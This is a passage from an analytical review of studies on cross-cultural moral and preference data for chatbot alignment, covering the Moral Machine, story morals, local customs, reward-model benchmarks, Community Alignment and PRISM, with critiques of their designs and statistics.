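Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine made people express preferences they did not hold. A participant who thought a car should ignore age could not choose that answer. When Bigman and Gray gave people the option to treat the characters equally, most wanted self-driving cars to disregard features such as age, gender and social status.

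Awad and colleagues published a reply defending their work. Their design has a good deal in its favour, because forced choices still allow for indifference. Visitors who don't care about age can choose on other grounds or at random, and their choices then pull the average effect towards zero. If everyone who gave age no weight did this, an effect of 0.49 would mean that age decided at least 49 per cent of the choices between young and old, and indifference among the rest couldn't explain the effect.

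The difficulty is with people who object to using age but don't choose at random. Someone may believe that a car should never consider age and still save the child when one of two strangers has to die. If she does so every time, she contributes as much to the measured effect of age as someone who wants age written into the software. Her choices show what she would do when nothing else separates the two strangers, whereas Bigman and Gray asked which rule people want cars to follow. A population could prefer saving the young in each crash and still reject a rule that requires cars to do it.

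Preference labels usually come from the same kind of forced choice. An annotator who thinks a chatbot should stay neutral on abortion may have to choose between two responses that each take a side. Her label then records which side she dislikes less. Developers might find a real difference between cultures in such labels and still learn little about what either culture wants from a chatbot. To find out, they would have to offer the neutral response as well.

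### Lessons from the same story

Life-and-death dilemmas are unlike what people usually ask a chatbot. Story morals are a more ordinary topic, and researchers can still give every reader the same events. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country with its own main language, into all 14 languages. Readers who lived in those countries and were fluent in the languages then wrote down each story's lesson, producing 588 morals, three for each story in each language.

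Readers drew different morals from the same Dutch detective novel. A Dutch reader wrote that justice sometimes works outside the legal system, a Korean reader that not knowing can be a remedy, and a Czech reader that even experienced people can make mistakes. One person could accept all three lessons, so the readers may have found different parts of the plot important without disagreeing morally about anything in it.

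Wu and Piper surveyed readers' preferences on five of the stories. Readers saw a summary in their own language and chose between two morals. Each moral came from that story or another one, and its author came from the reader's own culture or a different one. The researchers translated every moral into another language and then into the reader's, so that morals first written in the reader's language would not gain an advantage from more natural phrasing. Some pairs included a moral written by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The survey collected over 2,100 labels.

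Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story they had just read, but only slightly preferred morals from their own culture when both morals fitted the story equally well. The survey collected 210 labels for each of ten types of pair. Only one type compared a moral from the reader's culture with one from outside it when both belonged to the story, and one other made the same comparison when both belonged to the wrong story. A percentage based on 210 labels has a margin of error of about seven points, even if the labels are independent, so a slight preference is hard to measure with this design.

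The morals themselves also differed little by language. Wu and Piper used software to score how similar sentences were in meaning, with identical sentences scoring 1. Morals for the same story had an average similarity of 0.42 when written in different languages, and only about 0.01 more when written in the same language. The main text reports a p-value of 0.054 for this difference, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the full regression results give 0.005. Even if the lower p-value is correct, culture explains very little of the variation between readers.

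These results don't show that values are much the same everywhere. Readers were asked to choose the moral that better captured a lesson of the story, not the one they agreed with. A reader can recognise revenge as the lesson of a story and still think revenge is wrong. Half of the candidate types were also morals for a different plot, so fit to the story was bound to matter a great deal.

Readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition, including when the human moral came from their own culture and fitted the story. Wu and Piper suggest that fluency, polish or generality might explain this. When they had two language models tag the morals with Schwartz values, the chatbots' morals contained common values, such as security and benevolence, more often than the human ones did, and rarer values, such as power and hedonism, less often. Wu and Piper note earlier research finding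 that cultures differ most in how strongly they endorse these less popular values. A set of candidate responses for labelling written entirely by chatbots may therefore leave out the values on which cultures disagree, although the tags came from models and not from people.

### Following a custom or a preference

The survey of stories involved only the reader's culture, but *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) also makes culture part of the story. Its scenarios describe a person in a particular country whose own preference conflicts with a local custom. In one, a guest at a meal in India can wait for the host, as custom requires, or start while the food is hot.

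The researchers recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read seven of 63 scenarios, set in the participant's own country, a nearby country or a distant one. For each scenario, participants said what they would do themselves and what most people in the scenario's country would consider appropriate. The reported total of 4,098 judgements seems inconsistent with these numbers, since 200 people answering two questions about each of seven scenarios would give 2,800.

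The table shows how often participants from each country chose the personal preference over the custom.

| Participants from | What I would do (%) | What most people would consider appropriate (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1 | 30.0 | +12.1 |
| India | 23.9 | 18.6 | +5.3 |
| United Kingdom | 23.9 | 21.8 | +2.1 |
| United States | 22.9 | 26.8 | −3.9 |
| South Africa | 33.9 | 41.1 | −7.2 |

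On average, participants from all five countries followed the custom more often than not, whichever question they answered. As in the Moral Machine, the groups differ in the strength of their preference but not its direction. This may not hold for individual scenarios, because the average can hide cases in which participants from one country mostly follow the custom and those from another mostly don't.

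Which country appears more permissive depends on the wording of the question. Brazilians were more willing than South Africans to follow a preference themselves, but less inclined to think others would find it appropriate. The second question is about other people's attitudes, so participants who answer it differently disagree in belief, in Stevenson's terms.

The differences also don't follow a simple contrast between individualist and collectivist societies. Of the five countries, the United States scores highest on a common index of individualism and Brazil lowest, yet Brazilians chose the preference for themselves almost twice as often as Americans did. Borah and colleagues point out that people may follow a custom out of politeness even when they don't regard it as binding.

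A statistical model helps separate the effect of the participants from that of the scenarios. The country where the scenario was set explained the most variation in answers, followed by the participant's country. Age and gender had no significant effect. The scenario's country may have ranked first partly because the scenarios covered more countries than the participants came from, which gave the model more flexibility to fit the data with that factor. Still, the participant's country remained significant for both questions after controlling for the scenario's country. This is some evidence that people from different cultures judge the same kinds of situation differently.

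Participants agreed with each other least when the scenario took place in their own country. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share who chose the more popular option, so a 70–30 split counts as 0.70. They interpret the result as a sign of pluralism within cultures, and cite research showing that people see more variety in their own group than in others. For example, someone from Brazil may think of Finnish sauna customs as fixed rules but think that table manners in Brazil depend on whom you are eating with.

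A developer who wants preference labels to reflect how Indian users feel about an Indian custom would naturally ask annotators in India. But if those annotators disagree among themselves more than outsiders do, the majority answer represents them less well, and the outsiders' apparent consensus may be only a shared stereotype.

Much of the material also concerns etiquette. Participants followed custom most readily with food, hospitality, greetings and behaviour at work, and were more divided over gifts, privacy and offers of help. GPT-4o wrote the personal preferences, and the instructions labelled the option that followed the local expectation. Participants therefore weighed a labelled custom against an invented preference, which is quite different from a dispute over abortion or the death penalty.

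### Do participants accept the stipulated facts?

All these experiments rely on participants believing what the researchers tell them. Borah and colleagues' study of customs partly tests this, although they did not design it to. They told participants in the instructions that one option followed the local social or cultural expectation, then asked them to judge what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. If participants had accepted the description, one might expect nearly all of them to name the custom. Instead, they named the personal preference in 19 to 41 per cent of answers, depending on their country.

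Some of those participants may have accepted that the custom existed but thought that most people would forgive a guest who ignored it. Others may not have believed the description. Disbelief could also explain the low agreement on home customs. A participant from Ohio has no grounds for disputing what a researcher says about Ukrainian dinners, but she knows how people tip in Ohio. If some Americans accept a stated rule about tipping and others reject it from experience, they will disagree even if they all think people should respect local custom. The same figures would result whether participants held different values or different beliefs about the custom.

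The Moral Machine has a similar problem. Suppose the car can kill either two pedestrians or one passenger. A visitor who doubts that the stated outcome is certain, and thinks each pedestrian has an even chance of jumping clear, expects one death either way. She then has no reason to swerve to save more lives, even though she cares about saving more lives as much as anyone. If such doubts are more common in one country than another, the countries will seem to differ in how much they value saving more lives.

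The dilemma ends when the car stops, so visitors can also accept the stated outcome and add consequences of their own. Someone who spares a doctor may value status, or may be thinking of the patients the doctor will later treat. The weaker preference for the young in the Eastern cluster could reflect greater respect for the old, or a belief that families depend more heavily on their elders.

Ordinary attention checks test whether someone has understood a text, not whether they believe it or what they have added to it. Wu and Piper, for example, asked readers a question with one correct answer to check their fluency, and excluded about 15 per cent of responses for failing that question or an attention check. Fiction helps in one respect, because readers can't easily deny that an event in a novel took place. But they can still disagree about why it happened, which may affect the moral they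 draw.

Researchers could ask participants how likely they think each outcome is and what they expect to follow from it, then compare people from different cultures whose answers match. They could also vary one fact at random, for example by telling half the participants that the older person in a dilemma supports a family of six and the other half that he lives alone with no dependants. If the gap between two cultures is the same size in both versions, different assumptions about dependants probably don't cause it. If the gap shrinks when everyone is told the same facts, those assumptions probably explain part of it.

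Each test of this kind can rule out only the belief it varies as the explanation for a difference, and nobody can vary every belief. Stevenson's discussion of a wage dispute suggests which beliefs to test. He counted a belief as relevant only if changing it would be likely to change someone's attitude. Beliefs about wages fifty years ago or the colour of the car don't meet that criterion. Beliefs about who depends on the victims, or about what happens if an insult goes unanswered, are much more likely to meet it.

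## Choices between AI responses that are equally accurate

Participants in moral choice experiments all get the same facts, but chatbot responses can contain different factual claims. Researchers who want to use preference labels to study values therefore need pairs of responses that match on facts.

### Matching responses on facts

Some researchers write one response and change only its tone. Others ask a language model for several answers that reflect different values and keep those that seem equally sound, or collect many responses and discard the faulty ones. Whichever method they use, someone has to decide whether two responses disagree about the facts, which is difficult when the responses come from different cultures.

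Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*, developed a scheme for distinguishing contradictions from cultural discrepancies and applied it to Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infant health from separate collections of English and Spanish documents. Their software uses a language model to write yes-or-no questions about an English passage, then answers each question once from that passage and again from Spanish passages on the same topic. The language model then labels each pair of answers as a contradiction, a cultural discrepancy, no discrepancy or not enough information.

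Two answers contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. For example, one passage warns that the contraceptive injection carries a higher risk of blood clots than a hormonal coil, while another lists the injection as safe for women who have just given birth. A cultural discrepancy is a conflict between statements from different cultural frameworks. For example, a passage about Afghanistan says that most women give birth at home, usually with a grandmother delivering the baby, while a passage about Burma says the usual advice there is to have a Caesarean.

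A researcher could use this scheme to screen preference pairs by discarding the contradictions and keeping the cultural discrepancies. But the cultural category is much broader than value differences and also covers local practices, policies and institutional rules. Both childbirth passages are factual reports, and each may be true of its own country. An Afghan annotator who prefers the passage about grandmothers may only be choosing the one that is accurate where she lives. Two responses are fully matched on facts only if they are equally accurate for the place each annotator has in mind.

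Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues first tested three language models on 185 constructed examples with known labels. The models' F1 scores were between 0.88 and 0.96 on contradictions and between 0.81 and 0.89 on cultural discrepancies. An F1 score is high only when a model finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The models did worse on real documents. GPT-4o found no contradictions or cultural discrepancies, and annotators with health degrees often rejected the cultural label when the other two models applied it.

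In one pair, one answer said that all newborns must have a heart screening, and the other said that California only requires health workers to offer it. The annotators called this a contradiction, but the researchers thought both answers could be right in different jurisdictions. In another pair, one answer let a child with impetigo return to school after 24 hours of antibiotics, and the other after 48. The annotators saw no discrepancy, but the researchers saw a difference in institutional policy. The researchers concluded that the boundaries between the categories are unstable and that people need to check the results.

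Even a contradiction may contain a difference in values. One of Rosie's passages says that moderate drinking while breastfeeding is harmless, and another that no level of alcohol in breast milk is safe. Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues count this as a strong contradiction that needs fixing. They may be right, but calling something "safe" is partly a judgment about how small a risk must be before a mother may ignore it. People who agree on the medical evidence could still disagree about that threshold, and a screen that removes every contradiction would also remove this disagreement.

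### WritingPreferenceBench

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected preferences between texts they had screened for errors. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The writing tasks cover 51 categories, from poems and eulogies to product reviews. Twenty language models each wrote five texts for every task. An automated filter then removed about 15 per cent of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the instructions.

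Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A 3 meant the text was original and fit to publish, and a 1 meant it was formulaic. The dataset included a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the pair had no obvious confounding factor, such as a large difference in length.

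Ying and colleagues then tested whether reward models give the higher score to the text the annotators preferred. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Conventional reward models output a score directly, while reasoning reward models write an analysis before judging.

| Reward model | Type | Chinese pairs (% correct) | English pairs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | conventional | 53.5 | 46.8 |
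| RM-Mistral-7B | conventional | 55.6 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | conventional | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | conventional | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning | 73.3 | 81.8 |

The four conventional models averaged 52.7 per cent, whereas reward models reach 95 per cent on RewardBench, an older test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. Ying and colleagues infer that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect errors, and that the models lose most of their accuracy when there are none.

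The abstract contrasts the conventional models' average of 52.7 per cent with 81.8 per cent for reasoning models, but the second figure is the best reasoning model's score on English alone. The six reasoning scores average about 64.5 per cent, so the typical advantage is about 12 points rather than 29, and one of the six is no better than guessing. Despite the low conventional average, one conventional model, RM-Mistral-7B, did fairly well. It was right on 62.6 per cent of 1,200 English pairs, far too many to attribute to chance.

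Two of the published results look wrong. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English score, to the decimal place, in seven of eight genres. In the remaining genre they differ by exactly one point, yet their averages are identical. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to produce this match, so someone probably copied a row by mistake. The main result would still hold after a correction. Even if one of the two models had scored 62.6 per cent on English, the best conventional score, the conventional average would rise only to 54.7.

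The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched on length. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so some very long texts account for much of the gap. In Chinese, the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. Checking how often annotators preferred the longer text would show how well length alone predicts their choices.

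Accuracy could still affect the annotators' judgements after the automated screening. Their guidelines for essays, biographies and reviews included checking whether the facts, quotations and historical details were correct, so a factual mistake that the screening missed could lower a text's quality score.

WritingPreferenceBench's annotators judged originality, style and emotional effect. Their preferences wouldn't measure moral differences even if the paired responses were perfectly matched, because a reader can admire a story while rejecting its morals. The English and Chinese annotators' preferences also can't be compared, because the two groups had no pairs in common and the texts they read were written for different tasks. The English tasks avoided references to any one English-speaking culture, while the Chinese tasks followed Mandarin writing conventions.

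The selection rules would be another obstacle. When annotators disagree about a pair, their scores tend to cancel out, so the pair may fail the one-point requirement. If it passes anyway, the benchmark counts only the majority's choice as correct. This makes sense for a test that needs one right answer per question, but the pairs that divide people are the most informative ones for a study of moral disagreement.

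### The Community Alignment survey

Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that comes closer to comparing values. The polling company YouGov recruited about 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The sample of 15,000 was nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from a pool of 60, and chose one of four responses to each. Professional translators prepared French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions. Half of the Indian participants read Hindi and half read English.

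All four responses came from the language model Llama 3.3. For three of them, the researchers told the model to reflect different positions on a value dimension, then picked one response from each end and a balanced one. The fourth was the model's default answer, without any mention of values. About 70 per cent of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest used individualism against collectivism or attitudes to gender roles. The researchers chose these dimensions after an exploratory study with about 200 people per country, who could write their own response if none of those offered suited them.

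Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 1 for the secular-rational response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional one, then averaged each participant's scores. They did the same for self-expression and survival values. In all five countries, the averages clustered around the balanced position but spread widely, and a substantial share of participants fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

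Some of this spread may be noise. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default response, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time. An American who saw 14 prompts on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions would have had only five or six choices left, or about three per dimension if the two dimensions were equally common. Someone choosing at random among the three other responses would have an expected score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 over three choices. Scores would therefore spread widely around the balanced position even if everyone in a country chose at random.

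This calculation doesn't mean that participants chose at random. To find out how much of the spread is stable, a researcher could score each person on half of the prompts and check how well that score predicts their choices on the other half.

The distributions on both dimensions looked similar across the five countries. The clearest national difference was how often participants chose the default response. Americans chose it 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so the gap could partly reflect values, but it could also come from how the default was written or how familiar participants were with chatbots. When Zhang and colleagues put these choices back into the analysis, the scores moved towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational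 values.

The five countries may hold different values even though their distributions were similar. Inglehart and Welzel derived their dimensions from questions on topics such as the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion and national pride. The survey's prompts included requests for productivity tips, a wedding toast for an ex-boyfriend and electronics for a five-year-old niece. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. Values may also matter less to people when they judge a chatbot's advice than when they answer a questionnaire.

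The survey controlled for accuracy only loosely. The researchers chose sets of responses that were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible, but they don't report checking the facts. The pool included prompts like "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", which leave little room for factual error, but also "Who were the Normans?", where one response could easily be more accurate than another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the responses on considerations other than the chosen values.

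### What 21 language models leave out

Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge each answer against the balanced response. On responses from the human survey, GPT-4o's judgements matched the researchers' hand labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost every model's answers were, on average, both secular-rational and self-expressive. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

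According to the paper, the English responses match only 41 per cent of human preferences. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both dimensions. The figure describes where people's average scores lie, not how often they would choose a typical chatbot response. When Americans could choose Llama's default response, they picked it over three alternatives in 61 per cent of cases. Many people whose scores fall outside the models' range may still be content with an ordinary chatbot answer, at least on everyday topics.

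The uniformity matters for preference labels because the candidate responses usually come from these same models. Developers typically produce candidates by independent sampling, running a model several times on the same prompt with some randomness in its choice of words. Of the sets of four responses made this way, only 15 per cent included a response expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values.

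If a model produces a traditional response with probability $p$, the chance that a set of $n$ independent responses contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With four responses and 15 per cent coverage, the chance $p$ that any one response is traditional is about 4 per cent. An annotator would have to read about 23 responses to have a 60 per cent chance of seeing a traditional one. The actual number needed could be higher, because $p$ varies between prompts and may be close to zero for some of them. Adding randomness did not reliably help. It changed the wording of the responses more than the values in them.

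Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely to appear. They give a single model a short instruction to write four responses together and make them represent diverse values. The instruction doesn't name any values, but with it traditional responses appeared in 60 per cent of sets and survival responses in 53 per cent.

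For the prompt about procrastination, four independent answers from GPT-4o were variations on "Of course! What's on your mind?" With the new instruction, one answer treated procrastination as a sign that the user might need a break or some company, another suggested talking through the unfinished task, and a third recommended spending just five minutes on it. These answers express different attitudes to work and rest, but the difference is hardly a moral one.

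### Learning values from better candidates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of candidate responses affects what a model can learn. They used prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset with annotators from many countries, and compared three sets of candidates: independent responses from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from one model. GPT-4o, instead of a person, then chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value. They tuned two Llama models on these choices with four methods.

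The table shows results for the smaller Llama model tuned with direct preference optimisation. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged that the tuned model expressed the value better than the original did, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Value to learn | Independent, one model (%) | Independent, 21 models (%) | Negatively correlated, one model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
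| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |

Independent candidates fail because they offer too little candidate coverage, so GPT-4o's choice between them is often arbitrary.

The results are slightly less uniform than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that all methods fail with independent candidates, but self-expression still reached 67.6 per cent. They also report improvements across every method and value, but showing the smaller model examples of survival-oriented choices gave a win rate of 42.8 per cent with negatively correlated candidates, below the 49.4 per cent with PRISM's original ones. The improvements are still large for most combinations, and largest for the training methods.

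GPT-4o both chose the responses and evaluated the tuned models, which is reasonable for isolating the effect of the candidate responses. A method that can't learn from an annotator who applies one criterion throughout is unlikely to do better with people who apply several at once. But a method that succeeds with GPT-4o's labels might still fail to recover values from human choices, which also depend on style, accuracy and mood. None of the four methods trained a separate reward model, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn these values.

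Negatively correlated sampling also doesn't ensure that the responses are equally accurate. A traditional answer written by a model might be less accurate, or full of the model's own stereotypes of traditional people. Annotators who reject it might be objecting to the error or the caricature.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each conversation began with three negatively correlated responses and one default. They used a model to generate the opening prompts that many annotators share, and told it to avoid politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. The instructions encouraged annotators to raise religion, family or politics in prompts of their own, but other annotators didn't see those prompts. The shared prompts therefore mostly cover subjects where moral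 disagreement is mild, and the more contested conversations are harder to compare across annotators.

### Style also divides cultures

People from different cultures may disagree about which of two responses is better even when both express the same values and make the same factual claims, because they have different ideas of how one ought to speak. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Culturally-Aware Conversations* using 48 short conversations, which combine six situations, such as giving criticism or offering food, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee or grandparent and grandchild. For each conversation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote five replies with the same basic message in different styles, and the researchers checked all 240 replies.

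In one conversation, an employee asks the boss about a slide deck. The most polite reply says that the deck might benefit from less text and clearer visuals, if possible. The rudest calls it horribly cluttered and demands an immediate revision. Annotators from eight countries chose the reply that best fitted the culture they grew up in. Dutch annotators favoured directness and Japanese annotators favoured politeness, as earlier research would suggest. Nigerians preferred more insistence when someone offers food or gifts, and Americans preferred more openness about personal matters than any other group.

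Preferences also depended on who was speaking. Indian annotators wanted expressions of gratitude at work but thought relatives could simply expect things of each other. A single setting for how polite an Indian user wants a chatbot to be would not capture this difference.

The study had only three annotators per country, so one unusual person could change a country's result considerably. All three Americans were volunteers from the researchers' university, while the Dutch, Japanese, Mexican and Nigerian annotators were recruited through Prolific, an online platform. All the annotators read the conversations in English. The study is better evidence that style preferences can differ between cultures than of what any particular country prefers.

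The replies also show how difficult it is to vary style alone. In one scenario, a husband is worried about work and the future. At one end of the scale he says that he is scared, and at the other he says that nothing serious is going on, which is false in the story. An annotator may prefer the first reply because they think a husband owes his wife the truth, or the second because they think he should protect her from worry. That disagreement is partly moral, although the study classifies it as stylistic. In another conversation, a neighbour says either that the storm damaged the roof or that the roof might be affected, so the more indirect reply also makes a weaker factual claim.

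Differences in tone like those Havaldar and colleagues found could also be mistaken for differences in values if, for example, traditional responses tend to be more formal than secular ones. Neither the Community Alignment survey nor negatively correlated sampling holds tone constant.

### Designing a more decisive experiment

A better experiment would use prompts about moral questions that people disagree on. For example, a user might ask whether it is wrong to move an ageing parent into a care home when the family could look after them at home. One response could say that children have a duty to provide the care themselves, and another that they may put their own lives first. Both would give the same information about care homes, and fact-checkers from every country in the study would confirm that it is accurate for their country.

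Researchers would write each response in a warm version and a blunt one. Annotators would compare the warm duty response with the blunt alternative, and the blunt duty response with the warm alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if $v$ is the lead that duty gives a response and $s$ the lead that warmth gives it, the log-odds of choosing duty are

$$\ell_1 = v+s, \qquad \ell_2 = v-s$$

so $v$ is half the sum of the two and $s$ half the difference. For example, if 80 per cent choose duty when it is warm and 50 per cent when it is blunt, $\ell_1$ is 1.39 and $\ell_2$ is 0. Duty and warmth then each have a lead of about 0.69. This calculation assumes that warmth helps both moral positions equally, which the researchers could test by also comparing warm with warm and blunt with blunt.

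Annotators would then say what they believe about care home quality and about what most parents want, so that researchers could compare Indian and French annotators with the same beliefs. Some annotators would also get a neutral response or the option to declare a tie. The researchers would keep all pairs of responses on which annotators disagree.

Control pairs that differ only in accuracy would help show whether one country's annotators answer less consistently than another's. The effect of translation needs a separate check. Wu and Piper measured how similar the morals were that two readers drew from the same story, and found no significant difference between pairs who read it in the original language and pairs who read a translation. But small changes of tone may matter more in a short piece of moral advice than in a plot summary.

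Such a study could use a sample the size of the Community Alignment survey's, in which about 1,000 people per country answered each prompt. The margin of error on a difference between two countries would then be about 4.4 percentage points, small enough to detect a moderate disagreement on a single question. If most annotators in one country favoured duty and most in another favoured freedom, regardless of which response was warmer or what they believed about care homes, it would be hard to attribute the difference to accuracy, style or careless answers.

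## Multi-country preference data and the reasons annotators give

A preference label doesn't record why the annotator chose a response, so when labels from two countries differ, researchers have to infer the cause. Some multi-country datasets provide evidence about the reasons, because their annotators also comment on responses in their own words, list what a good response should do, or rank the values behind their own answers. The responses aren't matched on facts, so these records also show how much accuracy and usefulness matter relative to values when people judge ordinary chatbot answers to moral questions.

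### PRISM's conversations

PRISM supplied the prompts for Zhang and colleagues' tuning experiment. To its creators' knowledge, it was the first preference dataset aimed at value-laden subjects and cross-cultural controversies. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Most of them went on to have a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

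Each participant was supposed to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, such as religion or family, and two about something on which people in their community or country would disagree. The participant wrote the opening message, and up to four models answered it. The participant then rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software converted to a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each further turn. Kirk and colleagues instructed all the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings.

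The slider records how much better one answer seemed than another, which a binary label does not, but two people who like an answer equally may score it 70 and 90. The sample includes census-matched groups from the United Kingdom and the United States, and smaller groups from 33 other country-specific studies. All participants used English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

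Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so people disagree about whether a chatbot should share their values. Someone with firm views on abortion may not want a chatbot to voice them, in which case her labels will be weak evidence of those views.

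### Regional differences and shared topics

Participants chose what to talk about, so one group could give a model lower scores just because it asked harder questions. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort 70 per cent of the opening messages into 22 topics, such as abortion, immigration and recipes. They then tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic, after controlling for the type of conversation. About 11 per cent of the coefficients were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1 per cent expected by chance. For example, people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

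The groups still discussed many of the same subjects. Kirk and colleagues found that 84 per cent of small clusters of similar messages came from a mix of people at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists. People's ratings differed even within clusters like this, where the question was effectively the same.

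This finding is about individuals rather than countries, and other factors were not held constant. Each participant saw only some of the 21 models, so two people who asked the same question may have rated different answers. On the question about God, a believer and an atheist may also each have given low ratings to answers they considered mistaken.

Kirk and colleagues also compared how regions ranked the models, using 6,669 conversations in which each participant contributed equal numbers of each type. Google's PaLM 2 placed four positions lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama 2 model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Balancing conversation types doesn't balance the topics, however, because people in different regions may consider different subjects controversial.

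Some of these shifts may also be noise. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 participants were unstable, with no clear winner among the top ten models. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, which leaves at most 900 for all the other regions. Some regional rankings are therefore probably based on not many more than 100 people.

Part of the variation in ratings came from the form of the answers. Answers scored higher when they were longer, used numbered lists or ended with a question, and refusals scored lower. An annotator who gives a low score to a refusal to discuss abortion hasn't revealed her position on abortion. But these features explained only about 6 per cent of the variance, so content, topic and personal differences could account for much of the rest.

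The choice of annotators affected which people the chosen model suited. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans, their choice suited the US sample as a whole at least as well as the choice of a representative 100, but it suited non-white participants less well. Even the most popular model in the US sample was the favourite in only 45 per cent of the cases in which participants saw it.

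### Reasons in the written feedback

PRISM's participants wrote a comment at the end of each conversation, averaging 29 words. Yao and colleagues used these comments to study why people preferred certain answers. They selected 200 participants who had each held at least three conversations about values or controversies. The language model GPT-5.4 then labeled their comments on 775 conversations using seven kinds of reason. A comment could give several reasons or none.

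Only 11.4 per cent of the comments cited agreement with the participant's values or cultural perspective. Helpfulness was mentioned in 55.7 per cent, factuality in 29.5 per cent, fluency in 17.4 per cent and the presence of several viewpoints in 11.7 per cent. Yao and colleagues conclude that general quality shapes preferences more than agreement on values does, even in these conversations.

They also tested whether people cite values more often when the responses differ more in values. GPT-5.4 extracted up to five moral or practical principles from each response, and software measured the distance between the chosen and rejected responses' principles. The table divides the data into quarters by this distance.

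| Distance between the responses' values | Comments citing values (%) |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 5.7 |
| Second quarter | 15.5 |
| Third quarter | 13.9 |
| Largest quarter | 10.4 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that the share doesn't rise steadily. But if each quarter contains about 194 conversations, chance could easily produce the fall from 15.5 to 10.4 per cent. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 5.7 per cent in the quarter with the smallest value differences and the average of 13.3 per cent in the other three. People cited values less than half as often when the two responses expressed nearly the same ones, as one would expect if values affect some choices.

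The largest quarter may also contain some pairs that don't belong there, because Yao and colleagues assigned the maximum distance when GPT-5.4 found principles in only one of the two responses. Such a pair might consist of a refusal and a real answer. The participant would then have good reason to talk about helpfulness, even though the two responses wouldn't express opposing values.

A bigger difficulty is that PRISM's final question asked for feedback on the conversation as a whole, including what an ideal interaction would look like and what was missing, rather than why participants preferred one response. Someone who chose an answer because it defended the right to abortion could reasonably write that it should have included more detail. Kirk and colleagues also asked about reasons directly, using sliders to record how important each quality had been in choosing the response, but Yao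 and colleagues analysed the written comments. The sliders might give a better estimate, although participants tended to give scores near the top of the scale.

People may also leave out reasons that affected them, or describe those reasons in other terms. A devout user who asks about divorce may call an answer "helpful" because it takes marriage vows seriously. A wish to hear several viewpoints on a moral question can also reflect a value, such as tolerance. If no comment cited both values and viewpoints, the combined share of comments citing either would be about 23 per cent, roughly twice the headline figure.

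Yao and colleagues also coded the reasons conservatively, telling GPT-5.4 not to infer a reason merely because it could have affected the preference. They describe no check of its labels against a human reader's. In their appendix, they describe the labels as an account of stated reasons, not of what caused the preferences. That description is better supported than the stronger conclusion in their main text.

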